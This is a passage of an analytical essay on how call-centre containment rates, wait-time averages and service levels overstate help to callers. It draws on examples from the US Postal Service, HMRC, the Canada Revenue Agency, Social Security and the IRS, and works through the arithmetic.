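They also say that the total can be read as a measure of usability as well as cost, which is harder to accept because the formula leaves out the caller's own time. A menu that takes a minute to collect an account number gets the same 15 seconds of credit as one that takes ten seconds, and the hypothetical menu is credited with 13.4 seconds even though it fully handles one call in fifty. The shares of calls completed and abandoned, which the method also produces, are more useful than the total for judging whether customers got help.

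According to *Speech Technology*, BBN later sold whole-call recording and analysis as a product called AVOKE, and the speech company Nuance recorded a fixed percentage of its clients' calls from end to end. Companies could therefore pay to find out what had happened to contained callers. When the inspector general reported in 2021, the method was almost twenty years old, but the Postal Service still had no measure of how many callers gave up in its menu.

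### Hanging up because the answer came

The large number of postal callers who hung up before the closing message is weak evidence of bad service, because few people stay on the line for an automated thank-you.

Research on web search has dealt with the same problem, but search companies started from the opposite assumption to call centres, which had assumed that a caller who left had been served. According to *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016), search companies at first treated a search with no clicks as a sign of dissatisfaction. That became less reasonable as search engines began to show answers directly on the results page.

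In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda defined good abandonment as a search where the results page itself met the person's need, without a click or another search. The three Google researchers examined abandoned searches on computers and phones in three locales. They found that a significant portion were of a kind that the results page could have answered, and that good abandonment was more common on phones. They estimated this from what people had searched for, so they could tell that the page might have met the need, but not whether it did.

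In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), human labellers assessed 6,904 searches on search engines that write their own answers. They judged 93.5 percent of the searches with a click to be successful, and 53.2 percent of the 1,895 without a click, for an overall success rate of 82 percent. Counting every search without a click as a failure would have put the overall rate at 68 percent, and counting every one as a success would have put it at 95 percent.

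The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so 53 percent is not an estimate for ordinary searches, still less for phone calls. A search takes seconds and is easy to repeat, while a caller may have spent minutes getting to the right menu. In both settings, though, people who leave without another word do so for different reasons. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) lists satisfaction, dissatisfaction, interruptions and searching with no particular aim among the reasons for abandoning a search. The experiments it reports used mouse movements to tell good abandonment from bad. A phone menu has no cursor, but it has a record of what it had just played when the caller hung up.

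Good abandonment can explain more of the containment rate for some kinds of call than for others. It fits calls about package tracking and post office hours well, but not requests to hold mail. A caller who hangs up before the system accepts the request has no hold, and the organisation's records will show that. The uncertainty is mainly in information calls, though a log of whether the menu had read out the tracking status would separate many of the callers who got an answer from those who didn't.

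Containment and satisfaction can also rise together. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* describes a North American financial institution whose phone menu fulfils more than ten million requests a year, about half of all its calls. After a customer-centred redesign, containment rose by 2 to 5 percent and caller satisfaction by 10 to 25 percent for the kinds of call the redesign covered. McKinsey advises companies on such projects, so it has a reason to choose a successful example. Still, the result agrees with the postal survey, where satisfaction also improved as containment rose, and it is what one would expect if some of the newly contained callers had found the menu easier to use.

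### Averages from surveys

Published average success rates for self-service can be far lower than containment rates. In *Conversational IVR*, Giga, which sells AI phone systems, puts the average success rate of phone menus at 14 percent. Gans and colleagues wrote that many banks' menus fully served about 80 percent of calls. Banks get many simple balance enquiries, which may explain part of the gap, and Giga has an interest in making older menus look bad. The two figures may also measure different things.

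Suppose a customer calls to track a late parcel on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, hears its status each time, and on Thursday calls again and asks a representative to find it. A survey after each call could record three successes for the menu and one transfer. A later survey asking whether self-service had resolved her problem would record a failure, and both surveys would be correct. An average based on problems can therefore be much lower than one based on calls, even for the same menu and the same customers. Unless Giga's 14 percent and the Postal Service's 78 percent measure the same thing, it means little to divide the first by the second and conclude that fewer than one in five contained callers got help.

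A company could get a better estimate for its own menu by drawing a random sample of contained calls, including those where the caller hung up early, and contacting the callers soon afterwards. If 600 out of 1,000 replied and 360 of them said that the menu had solved their problem, the success rate among those who replied would be 60 percent. The rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 36 percent, if the menu helped none of the 400 who didn't reply, to 76 percent, if it helped all of them. With a containment rate of 78 percent, and ignoring sampling error, the menu would have solved the caller's problem in 28 to 59 percent of all calls. That range is still wide, but its lower end is well above zero.

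## Why worse service can raise the containment rate

A contained call usually ends in one of two ways: the menu solves the caller's problem, or the caller gives up. (Wrong numbers and dropped lines are neither, but the argument works without them.) The containment rate is therefore a sum:

Containment rate = share solved by the menu + share who gave up

Better service should raise the share of customers whose problems are solved, which raises the containment rate, and lower the share who give up, which reduces it. If the share who give up falls by more than the share with solved problems rises, containment falls.

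### How an improvement lowers the rate

Suppose a phone menu takes 1,000 calls. 300 callers get their problem solved in the menu, 400 give up and 300 reach a representative. The company then redesigns the menu so that callers can more easily find the right option or a person. Of the next 1,000 callers, 450 get their problem solved in the menu, 150 give up and 400 reach a representative.

| | Solved by the menu | Gave up | Transferred | Containment rate |
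|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 300 | 400 | 300 | 70% |
| After the redesign | 450 | 150 | 400 | 60% |

The new menu solves 50 percent more problems, and far fewer people leave with nothing, yet containment falls from 70 to 60 percent. Going back to the old menu would raise the rate to 70 percent again.

The phone-system vendor Interactions makes this argument. If a company counts abandoned calls as contained and many callers were giving up, a better system can lower the containment rate, and the progress will "look detrimental in the eyes of the Finance department". Interactions has a stake in the argument, because a client whose containment rate falls after buying its system may want an explanation. It calls the fall a "distinct possibility" and doesn't name a client where it happened. The arithmetic is still correct, but how often it matters depends on how many callers were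 giving up before the change.

Containment doesn't always point the wrong way. What matters is how each caller's call would have ended without the change:

| Change for the caller | Containment rate | Service to the caller |
|---|---|---|
| The menu solves her problem, where before it transferred her | Rises | Usually better, since she avoids the queue |
| The menu solves her problem, where before she gave up | Stays the same | Better |
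| She reaches a representative, where before she gave up | Falls | Better, if the representative can help |
| She gives up, where before she reached a representative | Rises | Worse |

A bank that adds balance enquiries to its phone menu mostly moves callers from representatives to an automated system that works, so its rising containment rate is probably good news. A company's rate will also rise if it lengthens its menu and moves the option to reach a representative to the end. Some callers may find an answer before they reach that option and others will hang up, but each of these calls raises the rate by the same amount.

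Interactions recommends reporting abandonment separately. In the example, the report would then show the share solved rising from 30 to 45 percent and the share abandoned falling from 40 to 15 percent, so finance staff would not mistake the redesign for a failure.

### One problem, several calls

People who give up often call again, and each failed attempt can add another contained call. Suppose 100 customers phone a company. The menu solves the problem for 60 of them on the first call. The other 40 hang up twice and reach a representative on their third call. That makes 180 calls, 60 from the customers the menu helped and 120 from the rest. Of those calls, 40 ended in a transfer, so the containment rate is 140 ÷ 180, or 78 percent.

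If the menu had transferred those 40 people the first time, the company would have had 100 calls and a containment rate of 60 percent. Representatives would have taken 40 calls in either case. The extra 18 points come entirely from 80 calls that failed to resolve the customer's problem.

More generally, let *p* be the share of customers whose problem the menu solves on their first call, and let each of the others hang up *k* times before reaching a representative. Then:

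Containment rate = (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)) ÷ (1 + *k*(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 60 percent, the containment rate is 71 percent if the other callers hang up once before reaching a person, 78 percent if they hang up twice and 87 percent if they hang up five times. A menu that solved nothing and let every caller reach a person only on the fifth call would contain 80 percent of its calls, which was the US Postal Service's target.

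Many callers do persist like this when they need an answer. Canada's tax agency sent some callers to an automated line that gave them no way to reach a representative. The Auditor General of Canada's *Call Centres* (2017) reports that 69 percent of callers who reached the automated system called back repeatedly until they got a person. Taxpayers have deadlines and money at stake, so customers with a trivial question would presumably give up more often.

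Counting customers instead of calls would remove most of the distortion. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), partly does this with its "digital containment" indicators, which show whether people who used its online services phoned afterwards. But according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC* (2024), HMRC was not yet following customers from one channel to another for all its services, and couldn't tell whether an online service had fully resolved someone's query.

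### What a contained call is worth

The USPS Office of Inspector General estimated that the Postal Service's phone menu saved close to $69 million in fiscal 2020 by containing nearly 12 million package-tracking calls. A representative cost $47.59 an hour in salary and benefits, or about $0.79 a minute. Tracking calls that reached a representative lasted an average of seven minutes and 27 seconds, so each cost about $5.91 in labour. About 10 million tracking calls went to representatives that year, at a cost of nearly $58 million.

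This estimate counts every contained tracking call as a saving of $5.91, including calls from people who gave up. It would be accurate if each contained call had replaced a representative's call of average length. But the inspector general noted that representatives get the harder questions, so they might have handled the simpler calls in less than seven and a half minutes, and the saving may have been smaller.

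Repeat calls also inflate the estimated savings. Applied to the 180 calls in the example above, the same method would count 140 contained calls, worth $827. But representatives took only 60 fewer calls than if they had answered all 100 customers on their first call, a saving of $355. The other $473 comes from hang-ups by people who later spoke to a representative. The $69 million must include some false savings of this kind, unless everyone who failed to track a parcel in the menu gave up for good, but nobody has published the number of repeat calls, so the amount is unknown.

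A company saves labour when a caller gives up for good. If it counts only labour, it gains as much from losing that caller as from helping her. By that measure, the redesign in the 1,000-call example would appear to cost the company $591, because representatives would take 100 more calls. After setting out the savings, the inspector general wrote that "it is essential that the Postal Service maximize its containment rate", despite calling the rate overstated in the same white paper. A manager who took that advice literally would have had no financial reason to care whether the additional contained calls came from callers who were helped or from callers who gave up.

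Such accounts also omit the callers' own time. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC's customers and their advisers spent 7.0 million hours in 2022–23 waiting to speak to a representative, while representatives spent 4.7 million hours answering and handling calls. HMRC's budget covers only the representatives' hours.

### When the hassle itself is profitable

If a caller who gives up was asking for a refund, the company also keeps that money. Marketing professors Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu modeled this incentive mathematically in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019), published in *Marketing Science*. In their model, the company handles complaints in tiers. First-level representatives can offer only limited compensation, so a customer who wants more has to take her complaint to a manager. Dukes and Zhu call the extra time and irritation this involves a hassle cost.

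A hypothetical example shows how this structure saves money. Suppose a representative can offer at most $15, and customers find pursuing a claim further as unpleasant as losing $30. A customer with a $40 claim would gain only $25 more by pursuing it, so she takes the $15. A customer with a $100 claim would gain $85 more, so she asks for the manager. The company pays the $100 claim in full and saves $25 on the $40 claim. If pursuing a claim were only as unpleasant as losing $5, both customers would ask for the manager and the company would save nothing.

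*Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), an abstract of an earlier version, states that the tiers are profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough. That version assumes that the company honours legitimate complaints, so a customer with a good case gets her money if she persists. It predicts that companies give first-level staff more authority when the product is expensive, and that higher hassle costs go with higher prices and profits.

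The tiers also discourage false claims. A plain-language account of the research, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), gives the example of a customer having to return a laptop to the shop to prove that it is defective. This stops dishonest customers, though it also inconveniences honest ones. Some hassle would therefore make sense even for a company that wanted to pay every valid claim, so hassle alone doesn't prove that a company is trying to avoid paying.

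The study offers limited evidence about real companies. Dukes and Zhu interviewed call-centre managers and examined incentives at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. One Indian call centre, working for a seller of language-learning products, forbade its first-level staff to give refunds and told callers who insisted to phone the American headquarters during business hours. But Zhu told the Star Tribune (*'Your call is important to us'*) that they had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not independently measured service across industries. The model shows that a company can profit from hassle under certain conditions, and the interviews show that some companies have the structure it describes, but neither shows how many companies chose that structure to profit from hassle.

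In the call centres that Dukes and Zhu describe, the first level is a person, so a customer who gives up there has already left the phone menu and counts as a transfer rather than a contained call. But Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay*, argue that phone menus, hold times and chatbots deter people in the same way. If a chatbot replaces the first-level representative, each claimant it discourages raises the containment rate and reduces the refund bill. The model is less useful for routine enquiries. If a caller gives up on finding out where her parcel is, the Postal Service usually saves only a few dollars of labour.

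### Obstruction, targets and miscounting

A company can report high containment while many callers give up. It may want them to give up, its managers may be focused on raising the rate, or its software may record hang-ups as successes. These causes can produce the same rate, so distinguishing them requires evidence of what the company intended and how it ran its phone lines.

Internal documents from the computer maker HP give unusually clear evidence that a company meant to make callers wait. In February 2025 the technology news site The Register reported that, under these documents, private customers phoning from Britain, Ireland, France, Germany or Italy would wait at least 15 minutes. Pixel Envy's *HP Adds, Then Retracts, Fifteen Minute Minimum Wait Time for Phone Support* reproduces part of the memo, which set the wait at 15 minutes "for each customer", so the delay did not simply reflect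 a busy queue. The stated aims were to steer people towards online help and "to generate warranty cost efficiencies".

During the wait, recorded messages pointed callers to HP's support website and chatbot. According to heise online's *Intentional waiting times on the phone*, HP checked every week how many callers gave up waiting and chose another way to make contact, along with usual measures such as satisfaction. HP dropped the delay after the press reports, saying that many customers didn't know about its digital services, but that their feedback had shown phone support was sometimes indispensable. HP created the delay to make callers leave the queue, though some of those who left may well have found what they needed online.

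In January 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee accused HMRC of degrading its phone service to drive taxpayers online. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, defended the charge with findings from the National Audit Office, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *PAC report criticises HMRC's customer service deterioration* (2025). The findings were that HMRC had stopped or restricted the calls it took on four helplines and was ending some calls after playing a message about its digital services. HMRC's chief executive, Jim Harra, called the accusation "completely baseless".

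The two sides disagree less than it seems. HMRC acknowledged steering people online and said this freed its lines for vulnerable callers and complex cases. The National Audit Office went further, writing that HMRC had felt it had no choice but to close phone lines, to catch up and to "compel people to use digital services". So HMRC deliberately made it harder to reach a person. It is much less clear whether it also deliberately let the remaining service deteriorate. The BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service* reports that 43,690 callers were cut off after waiting 70 minutes in the first 11 months of 2023–24, but the committee itself attributed this to a phone system that couldn't cope with the volume.

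HMRC also expected its reported phone performance to improve after it stopped phone service for some taxpayers, because fewer people would try to call and staff could answer a larger share of the remaining calls. Closing the Self Assessment helpline for three months freed 350 staff. HMRC judged the changes in 2023–24 a success and found no harm to tax returns or payments, but its proposals had not quantified the effect on customers. Some customers could not resolve their queries online, and organisations that give tax advice saw more demand.

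Canada's tax agency limited calls to its representatives to meet a target for waiting times. The target was for callers to wait no more than two minutes for a representative 75 to 80 percent of the time. Each of the agency's nine call centres had a traffic team to keep waits down. When the average wait approached two minutes, the team blocked new calls with a busy signal or a recorded message, or sent them to the automated line.

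Between March 2016 and March 2017, the agency received 53.5 million calls and blocked 28.9 million of them. Representatives answered 17 million. The other 7.6 million went to the automated system, where 5.3 million callers hung up within a minute. The agency met its waiting-time standard and reported that 87 to 90 percent of callers had got through to a representative or the automated system. The Auditor General of Canada counted blocked calls and automated calls of less than a minute as unanswered, and calculated that 36 percent of calls were answered.

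This target was for waiting times rather than containment, but the automated line had the same fault, because the agency counted every call to it as connected, however short. The containment rate for the redirected calls would have been 100 percent, since callers could not ask for a transfer. The agency's own analysis found that in 75 percent of the calls it redirected from its line for individuals, the caller hung up before hearing the main menu.

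The agency limited the queue partly because its old equipment couldn't send a call to a free representative at another centre or tell callers how long they would wait. It also argued that people would prefer a busy signal to a long hold, though it had never asked them.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Canadian case fits this well. Waiting times are informative about service if staff try to answer every call. Once the traffic teams had to keep waits under two minutes, they could do it by keeping callers out, and a short wait no longer meant that taxpayers could get through. The law doesn't explain the 1,000-call example, however. The rate in that example misleads even if nobody has set a target and everyone is trying to help customers, because the formula adds failures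 to successes.

The best-documented case of miscounting is the Postal Service, which counted callers who hung up in its phone menu as successes. Its containment target gave managers some reason to want a high rate, but there is no evidence that anyone made the menu worse to meet the target, and satisfaction was rising among the callers it surveyed.

Miscounting is probably the most common of these causes, because nobody at the company has to decide to do it. A manager who buys reporting software that counts every call without a transfer as contained will overstate her successes from the first day. If she then sets a target for the rate, the miscount can also lead to worse service, because her staff will find that a longer menu helps them meet the target, and the report won't show how the menu affected callers.

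### Whether bad service gets punished

Defenders of the containment rate usually argue that a company cannot gain much from driving callers away, because those callers will either phone again and use more staff time or take their business elsewhere.

The 1,000-call example can test the argument about repeat calls. Treat the 1,000 as first attempts, and let *q* be the share of people who gave up but later got through to a representative. Then the representatives' workload is:

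Old menu: 300 + 400*q* calls

Redesigned menu: 400 + 150*q* calls

The redesign reduces representatives' workload if *q* is more than 40 percent. If *q* were 69 percent, the share of Canadian callers who kept ringing until they reached a person, representatives would take about 576 calls under the old menu and 504 under the new one, an eighth fewer. But if each of those repeat callers got through on the second call, the containment rate would fall slightly, from 55 percent to 54 percent. A manager who looked only at that rate would not see that repeat calls had made the old menu more work for representatives.

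HMRC estimated that 72 percent of the calls it received in 2023–24 were "failure demand", its term for calls caused by its own errors and delays, by customers chasing progress or by customers' mistakes. Only some of these calls came from people who had failed to get help the first time. Still, the National Audit Office described a "declining spiral of service pressures and cuts", in which HMRC couldn't keep up with its calls, fell behind on its post and so created further pressure. Poor service did burden HMRC with extra work, but for several years that work left it with less capacity to improve.

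Taxpayers can't move to another tax authority, but where customers have a choice, a company with a bad phone menu can lose their goodwill. Dean found that frustration with phone menus lowered people's overall regard for the company, and the Marketing Science Institute's *Customer Frustration by Design?* warns that deliberately frustrating customers can eventually reduce profits. Zhu accepts this, saying in a University of Minnesota summary of the research that companies that depend on keeping customers for years use fewer tiers and offer more chances for redress, and probably charge higher prices to pay for it.

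The protection this gives depends on how much the company saves when a caller gives up. Suppose each customer who leaves costs it $300 in future profit. If a caller who gives up saves it only the $5.91 of labour, the company loses money once 2 percent of such callers leave as a result. If giving up also saves a $50 refund, the company can lose almost 19 percent of them before it is worse off. A shop with a rival across the street could easily lose more than 19 percent, while the only internet provider in a district might lose less than 2 percent. This fits Dukes and Zhu's claim that companies are more likely to profit from hassle where competition is weak. They cite United Airlines, which stayed highly profitable, with no noticeable loss of market share, after the video of a passenger being dragged off a flight in 2017, but that is a single incident unrelated to phone menus.

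A company can also lose money this way without noticing. Fortune (2024) reports that the effect of good customer care on revenue is hard to measure, and quotes a comparison with rubbish collection, which doesn't attract people to a neighbourhood but may make them leave if it stops. When a caller hangs up, the labour saved lowers that month's costs. If she cancels her contract the following spring, the company may never connect the cancellation to the call.

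## Failures left out of the count: the US Social Security and tax phone lines

Organizations can also get flattering figures for their phone lines by leaving failed calls out of the calculation, even if they record none of those calls as successes. Auditors have examined two large American examples, the phone lines of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. Frank Bisignano now runs both agencies.

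### Figures that passed an audit

People call Social Security's national 800 number to check on a claim, ask about a payment or replace a card. In the first half of 2025, the agency claimed waits as low as 12 minutes. Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff made more than 50 test calls and reported that over half never reached a person. On the others, the wait averaged 102 minutes. The sample was small, but Warren asked for an audit, and Commissioner Frank Bisignano agreed.

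In December 2025, the SSA Office of the Inspector General concluded in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* that the agency's published figures were accurate and that its phone service had improved during fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Social Security had served 68 million callers, 65 percent more than the year before, and its "average speed of answer" had fallen from 30 minutes in January to 7 minutes in September.

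"Accurate" has a narrow meaning here. The auditors took the data from the phone system, applied the agency's own definitions and got the same results. They also set out what had happened to all the calls:

| Result of the call | Calls in fiscal 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The automated system handled it | 35 million | 37% |
| A representative handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| Abandoned | 23 million | 25% |
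| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

The auditors counted about 25 million calls that ended without service. The agency leaves these calls out of its wait times, although people who gave up in the queue in March 2025 had waited 38 minutes on average.

The agency recorded some calls as "abandoned" when it had itself cancelled the callback. Callers facing a long wait could ask for a callback, but at the end of each day the agency cancelled any it had not made, and these callers had to start again.

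### How an hour became fifteen minutes

The average speed of answer covers people who waited on hold and people who accepted a callback. If a caller accepted the first offer of a callback, the agency recorded her wait as zero:

Average speed of answer = total minutes spent on hold ÷ (callers who held + callers who took a callback)

In fiscal 2025, Social Security representatives answered 9.3 million calls from people who had stayed on hold and reached another 23.8 million people by calling them back. Those who held waited an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. If callbacks are counted as zero wait, the average across all 33.1 million calls is 16.6 minutes, close to the 15 minutes the agency reported for the year.

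The callers whose waits the agency recorded as zero waited an average of 109 minutes for a callback. If it had entered their actual waits, the average for everyone who reached a representative would have been about 95 minutes. Waiting for a callback is easier than waiting on hold because the caller can put the phone down, but a figure called the speed of answer should still include that time.

Under the formula, the average can also fall when nobody gets through faster. Suppose 50 callers hold for 40 minutes and 50 take callbacks. The average speed of answer is 20 minutes. If 25 of those on hold switch to callbacks the next month and waits stay the same, the average drops to 10 minutes.

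Service got faster in 2025, however. The average time on hold, excluding waits recorded as zero, fell from 100 minutes in January to 19 in September, and the average wait for a callback fell from 152 minutes to 62. The auditors credited a new phone system and changes in staffing. From July, about 1,000 field office employees were available each day to help answer the national line.

Common Dreams and The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things* cite a Washington Post report that an earlier draft of the audit included a "total wait time", which averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. The figure was removed after Social Security reviewed the draft. The published audit still gives hold times and callback times separately, so the deletion hid less than the headlines suggest, but readers have to combine the two themselves.

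By then the agency had stopped publishing hold times. It had added 13 figures to its website in March 2025, including hold and callback waits, but in July it removed everything except the average speed of answer, the number and share of automated calls, total customers served and the share of calls answered within certain times. Staff told the auditors that these choices reflected changes in leadership (the agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year). Nextgov reports that Bisignano told lawmakers the agency had changed the figures to avoid discouraging people from calling. That is a reasonable concern, but the agency also serves callers poorly if they expect a 15-minute wait and hold for an hour.

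Warren said the audit showed Bisignano had lied about waiting times. Bisignano said the results were no surprise and that the agency was "serving more Americans at significantly faster speeds than ever before". Both could find support in the audit, because Warren was citing the time callers spent on hold and Bisignano was citing the direction of the agency's averages.

### Where the extra callers came from

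The 65 percent rise in callers served combines calls handled by representatives with calls handled by the automated system. The new phone system includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General. That is an increase of about 31 million calls a year.

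If the 68 million callers served were 65 percent more than the year before, the earlier total was about 41 million and the rise was about 27 million. On these figures, the number served by automation rose by more than the total did, and representatives served about four million fewer callers than in 2024.

The auditors did not check the 2024 data, though, and the agency has published other versions. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* puts the 2024 total at 31.8 million callers, about nine million lower than the audit implies. Figures that the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Susan Collins give 6.7 million automated calls for the first seven months of fiscal 2024, where the audit's monthly average would give about two million. The effect on the answer is smaller than one might expect:

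| Source of the 2024 figures | Rise in callers served | Rise in automated calls | Automation's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit (full year) | 27 million | 31 million | More than all of it |
| The letter to Collins (October to April) | 19.1 million | 17.9 million | 94% |
| The performance report's total, with the audit's automated calls (full year) | 36 million | 31 million | About 87% |

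Automation therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise, whichever 2024 figures are right, but it is less clear whether representatives helped more people or fewer. The Social Security Administration's press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), replaced "served" with "answered" and said that 65 percent more calls were answered in 2025. A reader would naturally take that to mean that 65 percent more people had spoken to a representative.

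### Counting answers instead of calls

Through April 2025 the agency also counted the automated system's responses instead of its calls. If a caller asked how to replace a Social Security card and then where to find her nearest office, the agency counted two automated calls. It corrected the method from May, and the auditors called the figures for May to September accurate. But the 68 million total covers the whole year, including the seven months counted the old way. The agency discloses this in a footnote to its performance report but doesn't estimate how much difference it made.

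The audit's own numbers show that the difference was substantial. In millions of calls:

67.8 served + 21.3 abandoned in the queue + 3 busy + 3.8 abandoned in the menu = 95.9

The agency received 93.5 million calls, but the separate counts add up to over two million more than that, even though the count of calls abandoned in the menu covers only May to September. If people abandoned calls in the menu at the same monthly rate during the other seven months, that would add about 5.3 million calls and bring the excess to 7.7 million.

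The letter to Collins gives 24.7 million automated calls for October to April, or 42 percent of the calls received in those months. From May to September, after the correction, the automated system handled about ten million calls, or 29 percent. Assuming the true share was 29 percent all year gives another estimate of the agency's overcount, about 7.7 million calls from October to April.

The two estimates agree closely partly by luck, because both assume that callers behaved much the same before and after April. That assumption may be wrong. A new law that changed benefits for more than three million people brought a surge of calls early in 2025, and some of those callers may have had questions the chatbot could handle. But if the overcount was around eight million, Social Security served about 60 million calls and left about 33 million without service, instead of the 25 million that the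 auditors reported. The number of calls served would still be well above the audit's figure for 2024, by about 46 percent.

### Who got a survey

Social Security invited callers to answer a survey after they spoke with a representative. On average, 87 percent of those who answered the question said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. The SSA Office of the Inspector General notes that the agency did not offer this survey to people who had used only the automated system. Those callers could leave feedback on the agency's website, which collected comments about all its services together.

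The survey therefore left out the 35 million automated calls behind the increase and everyone who gave up. Even if the 87 percent rate applied to all callers who reached a representative, that would be 29 million resolved calls out of 94 million. The automated system probably resolved many more, but the agency had no survey that could show how many.

Since May 2025, Social Security has at least counted callers who abandon its phone menu separately from callers the menu serves, which the Postal Service did not do. It counts a call as abandoned in the menu if the caller hangs up before giving a response or completing a task. By that definition, someone who asked a question, got an irrelevant answer and hung up would apparently count as served. The agency says it routinely reads transcripts of automated calls to find problems. It could estimate how many "served" callers were helped by checking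 a random sample of those transcripts to see whether each caller got a usable answer.

### The agency's claims for fiscal 2026

In October 2026 the agency said its performance in fiscal 2026 was the best in its history. Its average speed of answer that year was 5.6 minutes, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the announcement. The agency also said that no caller had received a busy message in six months and that call routing and automation had handled 40 percent of calls. For July alone, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average of 0.6 minutes (36 seconds).

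An average of 36 seconds could mean that almost everyone gets through at once, or that a few people hold while many take callbacks that count as zero. The agency's August press release gives no callback times, so readers can't tell which is true. The absence of busy messages is also hard to interpret, because the old phone system began giving them once about 12,000 people were in its queues, while some queues on the new system hold up to 40,000. Being able to join the queue helps callers if someone answers, but those who hang up after half an hour are worse off than if they had gotten a busy message.

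The letter to Collins contains better evidence of improvement. It compares October to April of fiscal 2026 with the same months of fiscal 2024. The line received almost the same number of calls in both periods, 48 million. Representatives handled 22.9 million calls in the 2026 period, up from 16.3 million, and calls without any recorded service fell from about 25 million to 12 million. The increase in calls handled by representatives doesn't depend on how the agency counts automated calls or callbacks.

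Part of that gain came at the expense of the local offices' own phone lines, where the number of callers served by representatives fell from 14.7 million to 11.8 million in the same months. Across both kinds of line, representatives served 12 percent more callers than in 2024, compared with 40 percent more on the national line alone. Critics quoted in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) argue that temporary staffing shifts move bottlenecks around without solving them. Bisignano dismissed the criticism, comparing it to booing at Yankee Stadium when the team is winning.

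The combined figures partly support both sides. More people reached a representative, but the increase was much smaller than it appears from the national line's figures alone. About a quarter of calls to the national line still ended without recorded service, in months when the agency's average speed of answer was 8.4 minutes.

### The tax agency's level of service

For years the IRS judged its phone lines by a figure called the level of service. In the 2024 filing season, when most people submit their tax returns, it reported a level of 88 percent, but its employees answered 31 percent of all the calls it received.

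Both figures can be right because they are percentages of different groups. The level of service was meant to show how many callers to the agency's main customer-service lines got through after trying to reach a representative. It excluded callers whom the menu had sent to an automated answer and callers who hung up before joining a queue. If 31 of every 100 calls were answered, and those made up 88 percent of the calls counted, then only about 35 of the 100 were counted, leaving out about 65. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two figures did not cover exactly the same lines.

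Some of those exclusions are defensible. A taxpayer who gets her refund date from an automated system doesn't need a representative, and counting her call as unanswered would make the service look worse than it was. But the level of service also left out callers who got lost in the menu and gave up.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, asked the agency to measure what callers experience, including whether one contact solves their problem. The office's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* records the agency's replies. The IRS said it had already replaced the level of service (LOS) with an "Assistor Service Rate" on 26 January 2026 ("assistor" is its word for a representative). But it describes the new rate as "LOS + Live Chats", which is the old measure with text chats added. Unless the IRS also changed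 the phone part, the new rate has the same gaps.

The agency also planned a broader measure, the Customer Response Rate, which would add written cases such as identity theft reports and requests to adjust a tax account:

Customer Response Rate = (calls and chats answered + written cases closed) ÷ (calls and chats received + written cases received)

The IRS says this will show the "overall percentage of taxpayer inquiries resolved". That would be true only if answering a call resolved the inquiry. Suppose 100 people call about 100 different problems. Representatives answer 80 of them and tell 30 of those callers to send in their requests on paper. All 30 do, and the agency closes 24 of those cases. The rate is (80 + 24) ÷ (100 + 30), or 80 percent, although at most 74 of the 100 people had their problems solved. Each of the 24 people whose cases closed counts as two successes.

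The Taxpayer Advocate Service made the same objection in general terms. It said the new rate could fully meet its recommendation only if it also measured whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved, because being able to communicate with a representative or a chatbot is not enough. The IRS scheduled the rate to start by 1 October 2026, subject to approval by its leadership. The Advocate's page still lists the recommendation as open with that due date, so it is unclear whether the rate is in use.

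The two offices also disagreed about calls that cut off while the taxpayer is talking to a representative. The IRS declined the recommendation to track these calls, saying it could not reliably tell whether the taxpayer, the representative or a technical fault had ended them without listening to the recordings or buying software to scan them. The Advocate suggested asking people at the start of a call whether they would take a survey, and how to reach them if the line dropped. This would remove much of the bias in end-of-call surveys, because people would agree to take part before they knew how the call would go. The agency could then survey people whose calls failed, though some would still not reply.

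### Chats marked "resolved or deflected"

The IRS also offers text chats to people who owe tax or have not filed a return. A chatbot with prepared answers responds first, and the taxpayer can then ask to chat with a representative. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined this service.

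At the end of a live chat, the IRS representative has to choose one of three codes. "Resolved or deflected" means she satisfied the taxpayer's inquiry or sent him to another part of the IRS. "Disconnected" means one of them left or lost the connection. The third code means she told him to phone the collection line. If the taxpayer left before reaching a representative, the chat was "abandoned", and the IRS did not consider it when assessing performance.

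TIGTA put the abandoned chats back in. Its figures cover February 2023 to December 2024:

| Result of the live chat | Chats | Share of all chats |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved or deflected | 290,181 | 46% |
| Abandoned before reaching a representative | 136,838 | 22% |
| Disconnected | 127,288 | 20% |
| Told to phone the collection line | 81,377 | 13% |

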